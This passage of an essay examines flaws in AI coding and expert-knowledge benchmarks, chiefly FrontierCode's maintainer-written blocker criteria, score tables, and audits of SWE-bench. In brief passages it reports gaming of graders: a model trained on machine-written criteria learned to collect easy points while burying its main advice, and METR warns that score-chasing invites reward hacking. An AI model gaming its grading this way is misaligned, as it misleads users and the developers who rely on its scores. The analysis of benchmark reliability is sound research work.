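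The exam's makers responded by having specialists review questions in biology, chemistry and health. The specialists disagreed with about 18% of the answers, and the makers set up a process for revising the exam. The true error rate for these subjects is probably between 18% and 29%, depending on whether a disputed answer counts as wrong.

The way the makers selected questions helps explain why the error rate is so high. They accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong official answers, and models get 80% of the other 95 right. The filter removes 76 of the sound questions and keeps 19, along with all five faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

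Reviewers could have caught these mistakes, but their instructions didn't require them to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and a difficult chemistry question can easily take longer.

### Turning a maintainer's standards into criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because a model is supposed to work out from the existing code what the maintainer would want.

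For each task the maintainer writes a list of criteria and decides which of them are blockers, faults that would make them refuse the change. The rest affect only the score. If B is the set of blockers, and w and c stand for weights and verdicts as in the medical rubrics, the rule amounts to

$$s = \Big(\prod_{i \in B} c_i\Big)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A change that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.9 if the missing one concerns style, and zero if it is a blocker. The model trained on machine-written medical criteria had learned to collect easy points while burying its main advice. With blockers, that strategy fails here, provided the maintainer chose the right ones.

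Different criteria need different checks. Ordinary tests show whether the change works. Before they run, a language model adapts them to the function names in the new code so that a correct solution isn't penalised for using different names. The model that writes the change must also write its own tests. The grading program runs these on the old code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the model may touch and how many lines it may add. A language model also follows the maintainer's instructions to judge qualities such as readability.

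One task in a C++ project asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used for every existing warning in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was correct, but if someone later redirected warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The change would have passed an automatic test of the output, but it scored zero because the maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

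Lu and colleagues also check the criteria. The task's author tries, as a lazy programmer might, to pass with a bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the official one to see whether it fails. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to make sure their scores differ. A more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro from all this, but it describes the figure in one place as fewer bad solutions accepted and in another as fewer errors of both kinds, accepting bad solutions and rejecting good ones.

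Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a harder version in October. It covers 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Some of its criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. Cognition also checked the official solutions more strictly, and in 80% of the tasks the official solution now differs from the one the project merged. So METR's maintainers may have had good reasons for refusing about a third of the human-written changes.

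### Scores and who reports them

The table shows some of the scores that Cognition published with the new version.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

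In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new record of 49.1%. These figures are average scores, and a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. Claude Opus 5.5's changes therefore cleared every blocker at least 45.5% of the time, and probably more often.

Cognition has an obvious conflict of interest, because it writes FrontierCode and also trains and sells SWE-2, one of the models tested on it. In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model with its score on FrontierCode 1.1, which was close to the scores of much more expensive models. SWE-2's score then fell by more than half on the new version. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and the new tasks seem to have been harder for both models, since SWE-2's lead hardly changed, from 5.8 points to 6.2. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the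 old version, that lead would probably have shrunk. Cognition also published the table of new results, in which its own product did badly.

FrontierCode's tasks are private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check the criteria. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" (*FrontierCode 1.1*) and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

A test doesn't need a list of criteria if agents' work can be compared with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

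Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects but led by less than four points on FrontierCode 2.0. Whether Fable is worth its higher price could therefore depend on which test more closely resembles the buyer's own work.

### Why a faulty test does so much damage

Random errors in training labels partly cancel out, but a faulty test affects every decision based on it, including which training data to keep, which model version to release and which research to continue.

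Suppose a developer compares two models on SWE-bench Verified, where 83.6% of the problems are sound and 16.4% are flawed. Model X solves 85% of the sound problems and none of the flawed ones. Model Y solves 80% of the sound problems, but it also passes 60% of the flawed ones by reproducing original fixes that were in its training data.

| | Sound problems | Flawed problems | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
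| Model X | 85% | 0% | 71.1% |
| Model Y | 80% | 60% | 76.7% |

The developer will choose Y, which is worse at programming. They will also conclude that Y's training data was better and collect more like it, so the next model will have memorized even more of the fixes. Running the test again, or adding more problems of the same kind, would give the same result.

Tests can also do harm when used as a source of reward, because rewarding a model for passing them doesn't encourage it to write documentation or follow a project's conventions. METR suggested that this might be why models do better on work that a program can score, and warned that pursuing higher scores could encourage reward hacking without making developers more productive.

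Safety decisions also depend on these scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of one of the risk levels in the company's safety framework. Tests that reject correct code could make a model seem less capable, and so less risky, than it is. Leaked answers have the opposite effect, and the two errors may not cancel out.

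### The cost of maintainers' time

The 150 original FrontierCode tasks took at least 6,000 hours of skilled work, at 40 hours each. Maintainers could instead review every change that every model makes. Cognition runs each model five times per task at each level of reasoning effort, which produces 750 changes per level. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing one level would take about 188 hours. The criteria would therefore save as much time as they took to write after 32 such sets of changes, which is eight models tested at four levels each.

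The criteria don't last indefinitely, though. Cognition announced a harder version less than five months after the first, and any task that leaks into training data loses much of its value. A company choosing a coding model for its staff would probably do better to have its senior developers review a few dozen changes to its own code.

Disagreement among maintainers limits what either method can measure. In METR's 2026 study, the gap between the tests and the maintainers was 18 points for one project, 23 for another and 43 for pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's unclear from METR's data whether the project has high standards or the reviewer was unusually strict. Writing the standards down makes the grading more consistent, as a clear criterion would have done for the psychiatrists who disagreed about AI disclaimers. But a FrontierCode score reflects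 what each task's author considers good code, and a different maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers.

Some of the checking now needs fewer experts. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while five engineers who each reviewed the same 286 identified 249. The two methods differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. An agent can find an overly strict test by comparing it with the instructions, but a reviewer can notice a missing test only by knowing what else the feature should do. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so it is unknown how many of those have tests that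 check too little.
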